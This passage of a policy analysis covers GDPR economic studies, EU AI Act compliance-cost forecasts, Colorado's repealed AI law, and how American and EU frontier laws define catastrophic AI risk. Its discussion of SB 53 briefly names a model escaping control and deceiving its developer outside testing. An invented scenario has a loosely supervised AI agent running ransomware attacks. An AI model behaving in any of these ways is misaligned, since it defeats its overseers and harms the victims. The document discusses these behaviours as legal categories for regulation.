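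Martin and von Grafenstein reject the price estimate, which was 20% in the version they discuss. The method assumes that the GDPR made storing data more expensive relative to processing it, but the law regulates both. The pattern across industries also looks wrong, because manufacturers showed the largest relative drop in storage, 40%, though they probably use less personal data than software companies. Investment in AI more than doubled in the US between 2018 and 2020 while it stagnated in Europe, which could explain much of the gap. A chart in NBER's *Firm Responses to the EU's Data Privacy Requirements* shows a steady decline for seven quarters after the law took effect. Either slow adaptation to the GDPR or an American AI boom would produce such a decline.

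In *The GDPR effect*, Carl Benedikt Frey and Giorgio Presidente measured how much of its output each industry in each country sold to the EU, rather than simply comparing Europe with America. An industry that sells 30% of its output to the EU is more exposed to the GDPR than one that sells 3%, wherever its firms are based. The analysis covered all sectors in 61 countries, according to their VoxEU column. Companies that targeted EU markets saw profits fall by 8% and sales by 2% on average.

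In the version published in 2024, Frey and Presidente reported that technology firms' profits fell by 2.1% but their sales did not fall. The firms spent more on wages and other expenses. The 8% and 2.1% figures refer to different groups of firms, so the second does not simply correct the first. But the 2.1% estimate controls for anything else that affected an industry in a particular country and year, so it is the safer one to quote.

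### Innovation in established firms

Established firms are less likely than start-ups or apps to disappear quickly, and more likely to change what they work on. Blind, Niebel and Rammer (2023), in *The Impact of the EU General Data Protection Regulation on Product Innovation*, applied difference-in-differences to the German innovation survey, which follows the same firms over time. They found a shift from radical innovation (entirely new products) to incremental innovation (improvements to existing ones). They attribute this to the law making firms reorganise their data, which revealed possible improvements, while compliance left fewer resources for entirely new products.

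The shift from radical to incremental innovation was small. According to Martin and von Grafenstein, sales from incremental innovations rose by 1.8% and sales from radical ones fell by 0.9%, while total innovation output did not fall, at least up to 2020. *The Impact of the EU General Data Protection Regulation on Innovation* (Rammer, Blind and Niebel, 2022), an earlier version of the study, even found that the law stimulated extra innovation. This appears to support the weak Porter hypothesis, which holds that regulation spurs some innovation, but it is hard to tell from the survey which changes were useful and which only served compliance. For example, a firm that redesigns its customer database to comply with the law may report the result as an improved product, even if no customer would pay more for it.

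The French labour rules that Aghion and colleagues studied had the opposite effect, discouraging minor inventions more than breakthroughs. This may be because the GDPR's costs depend less on whether a firm crosses a size threshold than on whether it tries a new use of personal data.

Firms' own accounts are much more negative. In 2019, 35% of German firms told the research institute ZEW that the GDPR had complicated innovation, fewer than 5% that it had helped, and 40% that it had no effect. Bitkom, the association of Germany's digital industry, asked whether the law had caused innovation projects to fail or stopped firms from attempting them. In 2019, 14% of firms said it had, but in every survey from 2020 to 2024 the share was between 56% and 100%. Martin and von Grafenstein, who report these surveys, think the effects may have taken time to appear. That is possible, but with such a large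 jump in one year, firms may also have understood the question differently from one survey to the next. The percentages also don't distinguish a firm that dropped a minor feature from one that dropped its most valuable project.

The few studies of the GDPR's effect on AI have mixed results. Frey and Presidente, as summarised by Martin and von Grafenstein, divided AI patents into methods that need large amounts of data and methods that need less. EU companies' patents for data-intensive methods fell by 1.5% and their patents for the others rose by 1.6%, while their total AI patenting fell by 1.1% after 2018. Cao and Kretschmer found that large American financial companies with more business in Europe invested more in machine learning five years after the GDPR took effect. Complying had forced these companies to organise their data, which AI also requires. But the sample contained only 11 companies,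 all rich enough to afford the work.

Medical researchers have made some of the strongest complaints. Martin and von Grafenstein cite a Scandinavian research group that spent more time on GDPR compliance than on research during a three-year project. Numbers are harder to find. One study attributed the movement of clinical trials out of Europe to the GDPR, but it did not account for the Covid pandemic. It also grouped the EU with countries whose data rules the EU recognises as adequate, and trials declined more in those countries than in the EU. In Finland, a national law on reusing health data harmed registry-based medical research, while the GDPR did not. Researchers who blame "the GDPR" may sometimes mean a national rule or a hospital's cautious reading of the regulation.

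### What people gained

The GDPR's main purpose was to protect people, but most estimates of its cost leave that benefit out. The easiest benefit to measure is reduced tracking. On European news and media websites, the average number of cookies from outside companies per European visitor fell from about 87 just before the law took effect to about 32 just after, then recovered to about 58. For visitors from elsewhere, the number soon exceeded its earlier level. Martin and von Grafenstein, who also review studies that found an almost complete recovery or no fall at all, conclude that online tracking declined slightly overall.

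Apps changed even less. *Before and after GDPR* (Kollnig, Binns and colleagues, 2021) examined nearly two million Android apps and found limited change in the presence of third-party trackers. A few large companies still controlled most of the tracking. Janßen and colleagues found that the share of new apps asking for access to sensitive information fell from about 50% before the GDPR to 44% afterwards. Part of that decline continued an older trend, and accounting for the trend reduces the estimated effect from 6.5 percentage points to 2.3.

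The GDPR also made it easier for people to refuse data collection. Estimates of the share who decline online tracking range from about 5% to 15%. More people might refuse if the choice were presented fairly, since many consent forms steer visitors towards accepting. Martin and von Grafenstein describe a well-known company that had to ask its customers for consent again. The share who agreed to at least some data collection rose from 57% to 72%, and the company's sales and marketing efficiency improved. But only 4.7% agreed to share their location, and only 3.5% agreed to let the company pass data to others. Customers could refuse uses they disliked and still keep the service. Those refusals would have harmed a new firm without customers of its own, since such a firm depends more on data from others.

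Visitors' choice to refuse tracking also makes it harder to estimate what websites lost. Several studies found that visits, advertising income or online sales fell by roughly 5% to 15%. But visitors who refuse tracking can disappear from a site's statistics while still using the site, so some of the measured loss reflects greater privacy rather than lost traffic.

Better data security is another possible benefit. The GDPR requires firms to protect personal data, and a firm that collects less of it has less to lose in an attack. The gain is hard to measure because prevented thefts leave no record. Reported breaches are also a poor measure, since a law that makes firms disclose breaches can increase reports even when fewer breaches occur.

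Other hoped-for gains have been slow to appear. The GDPR gives people a right to move their data from one service to another, which could increase competition, but few use it. Martin and von Grafenstein found only one empirical paper on whether the law increased trust, and it concluded that the law did not. The law did create a market for compliance software, and American companies came to dominate it.

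None of these studies measures the value of the privacy that people gained. CNIL thinks precise totals are probably impossible to calculate, but that researchers can identify the direction and possible size of particular effects. CNIL enforces the GDPR and has an interest in how the law's record looks, but the difficulty it describes is real. A 2.1% fall in technology firms' profits is a cost to those firms. Researchers could call it a net loss to society only if they also knew what less tracking, more control and safer data were worth to several hundred million people.

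### Weak comparisons and short windows

Most of the studies followed firms for less than two years after the GDPR took effect, and each comparison has a weakness.

| Study | Compared with | Follow-up after May 2018 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jia and colleagues | Start-ups in the US and elsewhere | About 1.5 years | Money that moved from Europe to the US counts twice |
| Janßen and colleagues | The same app store before the law | About 1.5 years | Google's purge and a maturing market |
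| Johnson and colleagues | The same websites before the law | To the end of 2018 | Other changes in the industry at the time |
| Peukert and colleagues | The same websites before the law | 6 months | Too short to show a full recovery |
| Demirer and colleagues | Comparable US firms | About 2 years | Faster growth of AI in the US |
| Blind and colleagues | Other German firms | To 2020 | Changes made only to comply may count as innovation |

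Studies underestimate the GDPR's effect when the control group also follows the law. Suppose the GDPR led European websites to cut their suppliers by 15% and American websites to cut theirs by 10%. Comparing the two would suggest an effect of only about 6%. *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance* shows that websites outside the law's reach did change. Estimates can also be too large if investment is diverted from Europe to the control group, so weak control groups can bias estimates in either direction.

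Martin and von Grafenstein note that nearly all the numerical estimates use data from about 2018 to 2021, so any harm that built up later would be missing from them. Some effects faded quickly and others did not. Supplier use recovered within months, but the cloud gap was still growing after almost two years. Surveys suggest that compliance remained a burden, since nearly 80% of German companies had not managed to implement the GDPR fully six years after it took effect. The short time frame is also hard to correct for with later data, because the pandemic and the boom in AI changed both investment and the use of computers.

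Lenient enforcement also helped online tracking recover. Regulators allowed many consent forms that nudged people into agreeing, which reduced both the law's cost to advertisers and its benefit to users. Stricter enforcement could have larger effects on both groups. The GDPR may not be the only cause of some measured effects, because an older EU law, the ePrivacy Directive of 2002, governs the placing of cookies. Firms may have begun to take that law seriously only when the GDPR introduced heavy fines.

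### The findings that hold up

The GDPR's best-supported harm is a drop in American investment in young European firms that depend on personal data. The drop began around the time the GDPR took effect, was larger among firms more exposed to the law, and remained when researchers compared industries within Europe. Its size is less certain, and the 26.1% figure measures the drop over a short period and relative to a booming American market. Nobody has shown that it lasted into the 2020s.

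There is also good evidence that large technology suppliers withstood the GDPR better than small ones, since two teams found this in separate data. Most of that advantage faded within months, but some persisted in advertising, which regulators scrutinized most closely.

Third, the measured effects on established firms were small. Technology firms' profits fell by about 2%, and sales of new products changed by less than 2%. Production costs rose by well under 1%, although the method behind that estimate is disputed. The large declines in these studies, a quarter fewer deals and half as many new apps, concern businesses that were young or did not yet exist. One would expect this pattern from a law whose fixed costs and uncertainty burden newcomers most, though other causes may explain much of the drop in new apps.

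## Broad AI laws in practice: the EU's high-risk rules and Colorado

Economists could measure the GDPR's effects because firms had to comply with it, but they cannot yet do this for the two best-known broad AI laws. The EU has postponed its rules for high-risk systems until at least December 2027, and Colorado repealed its law in May 2026, weeks before it was due to take effect. Anyone judging these laws has to rely on their written requirements and on cost forecasts.

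### One company under the AI Act

A company with 50 employees that sells software for ranking job applications must first classify the software under the AI Act. An annex to the Act lists sensitive uses, including filtering applications and evaluating candidates. The Act exempts a system that performs only a narrow procedural task, such as converting CVs to a common format, unless it profiles people. Software that scores applicants on their skills and work history profiles them, so the company is selling a high-risk system.

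The company must then manage risks for as long as it sells the software. Its engineers have to identify how the software could harm applicants, reduce those risks, test the result and repeat the process when new problems appear. They might find that the software gives lower scores to applicants with gaps in employment, which penalises women who took maternity leave. They could remove that factor, check whether men and women still rank differently, and record any risk that remains.

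The data governance rules require training and test data that represent the people the software will rank. As ITIF's *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?* (2021) pointed out, the 2021 proposal also required data free of errors, and no large collection of CVs meets that standard. The final Act requires error-free data only "to the best extent possible". Testing for ethnic bias is harder, because the company may need to know applicants' ethnicity, which the GDPR protects. The AI Act lets the company use such data to detect and correct bias, but only where strictly necessary.

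Before the first sale, the company must write a technical file on the software's design, data, tests and safeguards, and keep it for ten years. It also needs a quality-management system, meaning written procedures for designing, testing and correcting its products. The software must log its own operation, and the company must give the employers who buy it instructions that explain its accuracy and limits. Small firms can use a simplified technical file.

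To allow human oversight, the company must design the software so that a recruiter can understand, question and override a ranking. The employer must assign a trained person to do this, and must also tell applicants that it uses the system.

The next step is the conformity assessment, a check that the system meets all these requirements. For hiring software, the company does this itself, signs a declaration and attaches the CE mark, which also appears on toys and electrical goods. The European Commission preferred internal checks for most systems of this kind, partly because expertise in auditing AI was still scarce. The company then registers the software in an EU database, and after launch it must monitor the software's performance and report serious incidents. Breaking these rules can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is lower for a firm of this size.

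### Forecasts of the cost

The most detailed cost forecast comes from *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, which CEPS, a Brussels think tank, produced for the Commission with two consultancies. Renda, Arroyo and colleagues (2021) listed the activities each duty would require, estimated how long they would take, and multiplied the time by a wage of €32 an hour. For a system that costs €170,000 to develop, this came to 343 hours of work, or €10,977 a year. Additional staff, security testing and data raised the total to €29,277, about 17% of the development cost.

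Most experts at a workshop held for the study thought €32 an hour was too low for AI specialists. Staff time accounts for about four-fifths of the estimate, so doubling the wage would raise it to about €53,000. But firms would do some of this work without a law, and they would get faster at it. Allowing for these two effects reduced the estimate to €18,629 by 2025.

The quality-management system costs much more. Renda and colleagues estimated that setting one up and certifying a first product would cost €193,000 to €330,050, plus €71,400 a year for upkeep. These figures are based largely on the experience of one medical-software specialist at Philips, who described a firm with 100 employees. At the workshop, six of 11 respondents considered them the most realistic estimates. For most set-up costs, the study treated about half as fixed and scaled the rest by staff numbers, which gave a first-year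 cost of €216,000 to €319,000 for a firm with 50 employees.

That range is too high for the hiring-software company because it includes fees for outside auditors, which the Act does not require here. Without those fees, the range is roughly €156,000 to €231,000. The company would spend less if it already had a quality-management system, but it might also have to pay lawyers and consultants, whose fees the study left out.

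The Commission used the same study to reach a much lower estimate of €6,000 to €7,000 per system. It excluded the cost of making the software accurate and robust, since a competent firm would do that anyway, and the cost of human oversight, which falls on the customer. It then subtracted a third for other work that firms already do. According to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021), Commission staff also defended leaving out quality-management systems by saying that most AI companies already had them. That is doubtful for small firms, which Renda and colleagues thought were less likely to have such systems.

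Critics combined the study's figures differently. In *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*, Benjamin Mueller predicted that cost and a fall of almost 20% in AI investment. He worked at the Center for Data Innovation, part of ITIF, a Washington think tank that technology companies help to fund. He estimated that a small or mid-sized firm with a high-risk system would face costs of up to €400,000, which is 40% of a year's profit for a firm with €10 million in sales and a 10% profit margin.

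CEPS replied in *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) that Mueller had misused its study. The €31 billion appears to be 17% of the study's highest forecast of European AI investment from 2021 to 2025, €182 billion in total. But the study assumed that only 10% of AI systems would be high-risk and that firms already did part of the compliance work. Under those assumptions, the same forecast implies a cost of €2.4 billion, excluding certification. CEPS also objected that the €400,000 applied in full only to firms without a quality-management system.

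CEPS is right to criticize the €31 billion estimate, which treats nearly all AI as high-risk. The dispute over small firms is less clear-cut. A company that has to build a quality-management system from scratch could plausibly spend well over €100,000, which the Commission's €7,000 estimate doesn't reflect.

The European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *The AI Act* supported regulation but warned that high compliance costs could cripple small firms. For a company with €23.2 million in revenue, it estimated costs of €301,200 under one method and about €4 million under another, according to the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform's *AI Act*.

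| Forecast | Amount | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission | €6,000–7,000 per system | Data, documentation and information duties, minus work firms already do |
| Renda and colleagues | €29,277 a year per system | Five sets of duties, assuming the firm does none of the work already |
| Renda and colleagues | €216,000–319,000 in the first year | New quality-management system, upkeep, outside checks and one product, for 50 employees |
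| Mueller | Up to €400,000 | New quality-management system, a year's upkeep and one product, using figures for 100 employees |
| European DIGITAL SME Alliance | €301,200 or about €4 million | A model firm with €23.2 million in revenue |

All these amounts are forecasts made before the law was final. Nobody has measured the cost of the high-risk rules, because no firm has yet had to follow them. The GDPR gives some reason to think these forecasts are too low. Renda and colleagues cite a 2013 forecast that the GDPR would cost the average small or mid-sized firm about €3,000 to €7,200 a year. In a later survey cited by the Commission, 40% of such firms said they had spent more than €10,000 in the first year. The comparison is rough because the first year includes one-off costs.

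### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025 the Commission proposed two regulations, together called the Digital Omnibus, to loosen its digital rules. One would delay the AI Act's high-risk rules until technical standards were ready, but no later than December 2027 for uses such as hiring. It would also extend relief for small firms to somewhat larger ones, and let companies skip registration if they considered their systems exempt.

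The other regulation would change the GDPR. It would narrow the definition of personal data for companies that cannot identify the people concerned, and make it easier to train AI on personal data without consent. Firms would have to report only data breaches likely to put people at high risk, and would have 96 hours instead of 72 to do so. The Commission forecast that the whole package, which also covered data sharing and cybersecurity, would save up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029.

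More than 100 civil-society groups and trade unions opposed the plans, arguing that the Commission was dismantling basic protections in the name of simplification. Privacy campaigners such as the Austrian group noyb warned that companies could escape the GDPR by claiming they could not identify anyone in their data. Critics of the AI changes objected that people would wait longer for protection and that, without registration, nobody outside a company could tell that it had exempted itself.

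Parliament and the member states kept some of those protections when they adopted the AI half in mid-2026. They simplified registration for exempt systems but refused to abolish it, and they kept the strict-necessity test for using sensitive data to detect bias, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026). They also banned AI systems that make sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, but weakened firms' duty to ensure that their staff understand AI. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amends the AI Act and the EU's aviation and machinery rules, but not the GDPR.

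The new law replaced the Commission's flexible delay with fixed dates. The rules for hiring, credit, education and similar uses now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. The rules for AI built into products such as medical devices and toys apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. Most of the duties in the walk-through above are unchanged.

The delay was mainly due to late standards, which are supposed to turn phrases such as "sufficiently representative" into tests a firm can run. In 2021 the Commission expected a large set of them within three or four years, in time for the law. Without them, the hiring-software company would have had to guess what compliance meant. The delay spares firms that guesswork but does not reduce their duties.

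Cooley explains that if a system is already on the market when the rules start to apply, the company can keep selling it without meeting them, as long as its design does not change significantly. The hiring-software company could therefore avoid the duties by launching before December 2027 and leaving the design alone. This would discourage it from making improvements, including ones that reduce bias.

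### Colorado's repeal

Colorado's SB 24-205, signed in May 2024, covered AI that played a substantial part in decisions about jobs, housing, education, health care and other necessities. It required developers and the firms that used their systems to take reasonable care to protect people from discrimination. These firms also needed a risk-management programme and annual impact assessments. People had the right to be notified, to correct their data and to appeal, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* (2026). Employers with fewer than 50 staff were exempt from much of this if they did not train the system on their own data.

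Governor Jared Polis signed the law with reservations and asked legislators to revise it before it was due to take effect in February 2026. They failed to agree on revisions in 2025 and instead postponed the law until 30 June 2026. Elon Musk's xAI then challenged it in court, and the US Justice Department intervened on xAI's side. A federal magistrate judge blocked the state from enforcing the law on 27 April 2026, according to McDermott's *Colorado AI bill signed after predecessor’s enforcement blocked* (2026). On 14 May Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189, which takes effect on 1 January 2027.

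Colorado's replacement law still covers AI in many kinds of important decisions, but it requires much less. ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* reports that the law drops the duty of care and the annual impact assessments but retains duties to disclose the use of AI and keep records. Only the attorney general can enforce it, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation.

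Colorado's new law also changed liability, according to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation*. Under the old law, a developer might have had to pay for an entire loss that an employer had partly caused. Now each pays according to its share of the fault, and the developer is liable only for uses it intended, advertised or agreed to. This matters to small developers, whose largest risk may come from a customer's mistake.

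Technology companies had warned that the 2024 law would drive firms away from Colorado, according to Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation*. EPIC, a privacy group, objected in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) that the rewrite removed important safety and testing requirements. Because the original law never took effect, there is no evidence of how many firms would have left or how much discrimination it would have prevented.

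### AI products that reached Europe late

Several well-known AI products reached Europeans late, and critics often blame the AI Act. The companies and regulators involved mostly gave other reasons.

| Product | What happened | Stated cause |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's ChatGPT | Unavailable in Italy for four weeks in 2023 | GDPR |
| Google's Bard | Opened in the EU in July 2023, almost four months after the US and Britain | GDPR |
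| Meta AI | Postponed in June 2024; a limited version arrived in March 2025 | GDPR |
| Meta's multimodal Llama models | Withheld from the EU in 2024 | "Unpredictable" European regulation |
| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | Arrived in the EU on 31 March 2025, five months after the US | Digital Markets Act |

On 31 March 2023, Italy's data-protection authority announced an order that stopped OpenAI from processing Italian users' data. It said that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting personal data on a large scale to train its models, told people too little about this, and did not check users' ages. OpenAI blocked access to ChatGPT from Italy, then restored it on 28 April after adding clearer notices, an age check and a way to object to the use of personal data for training.

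In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky found that after Italy blocked ChatGPT, the output of Italian developers on GitHub, a site for sharing code, fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered. Many Italians turned to tools that hid their location. In return for the brief loss of output, users gained some control over their data.

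Apple blamed its delay on the Digital Markets Act, which is a competition law, not a privacy law. The act makes the largest technology companies open parts of their systems to rivals, and Apple said this could put users' security at risk. Apple was fighting the act at the time and had an interest in showing that the law hurt customers. Meta likewise wanted looser rules on training AI on Europeans' posts. A company's stated reason is therefore weak evidence that a law made the delay unavoidable.

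These cases are weak evidence about the high-risk rules, which applied to none of the products. A company might still delay a launch because it expects future AI rules to be costly. But this list covers only famous products, and nobody has a full count of delayed or cancelled launches, especially those by small firms.

### The case for regulating present harms

Supporters of broad AI laws point to harms that have already happened. Renda and colleagues called bias and discrimination perhaps the most widely documented risk that AI poses to fundamental rights. The Dutch tax authority used a risk model to select childcare-benefit claims for checks, and foreign nationality raised a person's risk score. Officials wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud and demanded that many repay large sums. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. The harm was serious, but no American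 frontier law would cover it.

Discrimination is already illegal, as opponents point out, but a rejected applicant rarely knows that software ranked them low and cannot see whether it treated others differently. In the United States, Derek Mobley has sued Workday, which makes hiring software, claiming its tools screened out older applicants. In May 2025, more than two years after Mobley first sued, a judge allowed the age claims to go forward as a collective action, without deciding whether the software discriminates. Test results and logs of the kind the AI Act requires would help settle such a case sooner. The Commission also found that existing rights law bound employers but left gaps in software makers' duties.

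The Commission also argued against exempting small firms, because a small software company can affect millions of people. A flawed product for ranking job applicants can get the same person rejected by every employer that uses it, while a prejudiced recruiter harms only the people who apply to one employer.

The required work may not prevent much discrimination, which weakens this defence. Renda and colleagues acknowledge that a system trained on representative data can still make biased decisions, and some of the people they consulted thought testing the system's outputs would be enough. A simple duty to test rankings for bias and publish the results might achieve much of the benefit with less paperwork.

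Whether the full set of duties is worth its cost also depends on how many people a product affects. If the company spends €231,000 in its first year and its software ranks 100,000 applicants, compliance costs €2.31 per applicant. If the software ranks only 2,000, compliance costs about €115 per applicant, and the company may decide not to sell the software.

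## How laws define catastrophic harm

American frontier laws leave hiring software and most other everyday uses of AI to other laws, mainly through how they define catastrophic harm. In California's SB 53, the definition of "catastrophic risk" determines what a large developer's safety framework must address, which risk assessments the developer must summarise for the public and the state, and which dangers its safety staff can report without fear of retaliation. Even a serious harm creates few duties under SB 53 if it falls outside that definition.

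### California's definition, part by part

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines catastrophic risk rather than catastrophic harm, so its duties apply before anyone is hurt. The risk must be "foreseeable and material", which excludes dangers that nobody could have anticipated and presumably those with a negligible chance of happening, though the statute sets no numerical threshold.

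Deaths and serious injuries both count toward the casualty threshold of more than 50 people, so three deaths and 48 serious injuries are enough. The $1 billion threshold for property damage is separate, so an incident with 40 injuries and $900 million in damage would meet neither. Property includes intangible property, but a fall in share value does not count as damage. Without that exception, bad news that cut the value of a company's stock by $2 billion might qualify even if nothing had been destroyed.

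All the harm must come from a single incident, which the statute does not define. An explosion is clearly one incident, but a computer worm that spreads through thousands of companies for a month could be one incident or thousands.

The model must also "materially contribute" to the harm. This test is looser than causation, so a model that helped make a weapon can meet it even if a terrorist releases the weapon. But the statute does not define how much help is material. An early version of SB 1047, the bill that Newsom vetoed, was more precise. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, it covered harm that would be significantly more difficult to cause without the model.

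Finally, the harm must arise in one of three ways: through weapons, through cyberattacks or other crimes without meaningful human oversight, or through a model's escape from control. Only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons count, so help with guns or ordinary explosives does not. Besides cyberattacks, the only crimes that count are murder, assault, extortion and theft. Escape from control counts even without a crime, but the harm must still reach one of the two thresholds.

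The condition about human oversight leaves a gap. If a hacker uses a model to write malicious code and directs every step of an attack on a power grid, the model is acting under human oversight, so the definition doesn't cover the attack. This gap is more serious with models as capable as Mythos.

The definition has three exemptions. The first covers information publicly available in a substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model. Output that repeats a chemistry textbook is therefore exempt, but a diagnosis of why a particular user's experiment failed probably is not. The second covers lawful activity of the federal government, which would include most military use. The third covers harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute, which adds little to the main test.

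SB 53 sets a lower bar for the "critical safety incidents" that developers must report. They must report even a single injury if it results from loss of control of a model or from theft of its weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. They must also report a model that deceives them outside a test in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. But they don't have to report a theft of weights if it hasn't yet led to an injury or death, even though the thief could misuse the model later.

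It is also unclear how the law treats an attack that does less harm than it could have. If a weapon that could have killed 500 people kills 12, a developer could argue that the catastrophic risk never materialised and that it has nothing to report.

### How other definitions differ

| Law | Minimum harm | Single incident? | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | "Mass casualties", with no number, or for some harms $500 million in damage | No | The four weapon types, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, crimes by a model with limited oversight, and other harms of comparable severity |
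| RAISE Act as first passed | 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | No | The four weapon types and a wide range of crimes by a model acting alone |
| SB 53, the amended RAISE Act and Illinois SB 315 | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage | Yes | The three routes above |
| EU Code of Practice | No number | No | Four named risks, plus others that the developer identifies |

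The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have closed the gap for attacks that people direct, because it covered a model that gave precise instructions for a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. It also counted a series of attacks together. Its last category, other grave harms of comparable severity, could have covered dangers nobody had thought of yet. But because the bill could block a release, developers would have had to guess what that category included before each launch. The same vagueness would be less of a problem in a law that mainly requires disclosure.

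New York's amendment appears to make its law stricter by lowering the number of casualties needed for harm to count as catastrophic. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025) counted harm to 100 or more people, and the Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) counts harm to more than 50. California made the same change to SB 53, whose threshold was more than 100 people in a July 2025 draft, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

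The exact casualty threshold probably matters less than it seems to. A developer testing whether its model could help someone make a nerve agent cannot predict whether an attack would injure 60 people or 160, so it would run the same tests under either threshold.

Other parts of New York's amendment matter more. The first version covered any crime under the state's penal law that requires intent, recklessness or gross negligence. The amended version covers only cyberattacks and four kinds of crime, and all the harm must come from a single incident. The short list of crimes is more specific than the original bill, which Governor Hochul had complained imposed duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine.

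The amendment widened the definition by adding models that evade control and by dropping a special rule for harm inflicted by a human criminal. That rule had counted such harm only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor, the crime was a foreseeable result of those activities, and the developer could reasonably have prevented it.

The EU's AI Act instead defines a systemic risk as one that is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, has a significant impact on the EU market, and can spread at scale. The definition includes harm to fundamental rights and to society as a whole. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), a voluntary way to comply with the Act, turns this definition into a procedure in which developers must always assess four risks, as the Georgetown research centre CSET explains. Three of these, weapons, cyberattacks and loss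 of control, resemble California's list, though the EU's cyber category includes helping human attackers.

The EU's fourth named risk is harmful manipulation, meaning the strategic distortion of what people believe or do, when it targets large populations or people who make high-stakes decisions. The code emphasizes manipulation through long conversations in which users cannot reasonably detect the influence.

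Developers must then look for further risks. The code's examples include discrimination, loss of privacy, damage to public mental health, concentration of power and harm to animals. Developers decide which of these are systemic by considering factors such as how fast the harm would spread and how hard it would be to reverse. The code covers far more than California's definition, but it doesn't cover ordinary hiring software, because a simple ranking tool poses no risk specific to the most advanced models.

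Rules that cover many harms can still apply to only a few companies. In the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting say they assumed that only about 5 to 15 developers would have these duties.

### Three invented cases

Assume that the developer could have foreseen the harm in each of these cases.

In the first example, a group with little training uses a frontier model to make a chemical weapon. Over several weeks, the model works out why their attempts are failing, as an experienced chemist would. They release the chemical in a concert hall, killing 20 people and seriously injuring 90. The attack meets California's definition because it is a single incident with 110 victims, chemical weapons are on the law's list, and the group could not have found such tailored help in a library.

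In the second, a health app built on a frontier model gives wrong advice about drug doses, and 400 users suffer serious injuries over a year. The number of victims is almost eight times the floor, but the case falls clearly outside the definition. The injuries happen separately. Bad medical advice is also not one of the three routes, so the definition would exclude the case even if all 400 people took the wrong dose on the same day. Under the EU code, a developer would at least have to consider whether its model posed such a risk to public health.

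In the third, a criminal gang tells an AI agent to break into shipping companies and demand ransoms. The gang chooses the industry and checks on the agent once a day. Over three weeks the agent uses one software flaw to break into 40 companies. They pay $150 million in ransoms, lose data and equipment worth $500 million, and lose $700 million in sales. The total value of their shares falls by $3 billion.

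Lawyers could argue about almost every part of the third case. A daily check might or might not be meaningful oversight. The break-ins might count as 40 incidents or as one, since they share a flaw and an attacker. The fall in share prices does not count, and the ransoms and destroyed property come to only $650 million. The total passes $1 billion only if lost sales count as a loss of property, which the statute does not settle.

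The answer would decide whether the developer had to report the attack, since nobody was injured. SB 1047 would have been less ambiguous, because it covered a series of attacks and its threshold was $500 million. But a lawyer could still have disputed whether the shipping companies were critical infrastructure.

### Why these harms might deserve their own law

Much of the law relies on people learning from accidents. After a faulty product injures people, courts award compensation, the maker fixes the product and regulators revise their rules. This works badly if the first accident is a pandemic, because the damage would be irreversible and the lessons would come too late for most of the victims.

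The largest disasters differ from smaller ones because society may not be able to tolerate even one in order to learn how to prevent the next. Irreversibility alone does not distinguish them, since one death is as permanent as 51. California's definition uses the size of the harm to identify such disasters, but this works only roughly, because a company can recover from $1.1 billion in property damage.

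Liability can also give a company too little reason to prevent a catastrophe, because the company cannot pay out more than it owns. Suppose a developer worth $5 billion has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of contributing to a disaster that does $200 billion in damage. The expected harm is $200 million a year, but the developer can lose only $5 billion, so its own expected loss is $5 million a year. Even if courts always held it fully liable, it would have no financial reason to spend $50 million a year on a safeguard that removed the risk, although the public would gain four times that amount. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem, and it is a standard argument for setting safety rules in advance instead of relying on lawsuits afterwards.

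The argument is weaker for disasters just above California's minimum thresholds. If courts awarded $10 million for each death, 51 deaths would cost $510 million, about a year's revenue for the smallest company that California counts as large. The richest developers could easily pay that, so fear of lawsuits might be enough to make them guard against the smaller disasters in the definition, if victims could prove that the model contributed to the harm.

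Catastrophes also harm people who aren't the developer's customers. A person who dislikes a chatbot's answers can switch to another, but the people in the concert hall may never have used the model and couldn't reward a safer developer with their business. This is a good reason for regulation, but it applies to other harms too, such as when an employer ranks job applicants with software they didn't choose.

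Only one of the three reasons, the inability to pay, depends directly on the size of the disaster. Together, the three make a good case for special rules on the largest disasters, but not for ignoring smaller ones.

A short list also tells developers what to test for, which avoids some of the cost of vague standards. A developer following the EU code has to decide for itself whether its model endangers something as broad as public mental health or democratic processes. Two careful companies could spend very different amounts on this and reach different answers.

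### The case for a longer list

Some of the worst outcomes might never produce a single incident. If millions of people relied on a few models for news and advice, and those models steadily favoured one party or company, public opinion could shift over years without any event that a developer had to report. AI could also help a government or firm gather power that others could not take back. Such a change might be as hard to reverse as a disaster with many deaths, and irreversibility is supposedly what sets catastrophes apart from other harms.

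Small losses can also add up to more than California's property floor. A scam that takes $600 from each of two million people costs them $1.2 billion. A court might call this a single incident of theft if one AI agent ran the scam without supervision, but almost certainly not if 5,000 criminals each used the same model to cheat 400 people, even though the total loss would be the same. The same problem arises with injuries, as in the health app example.

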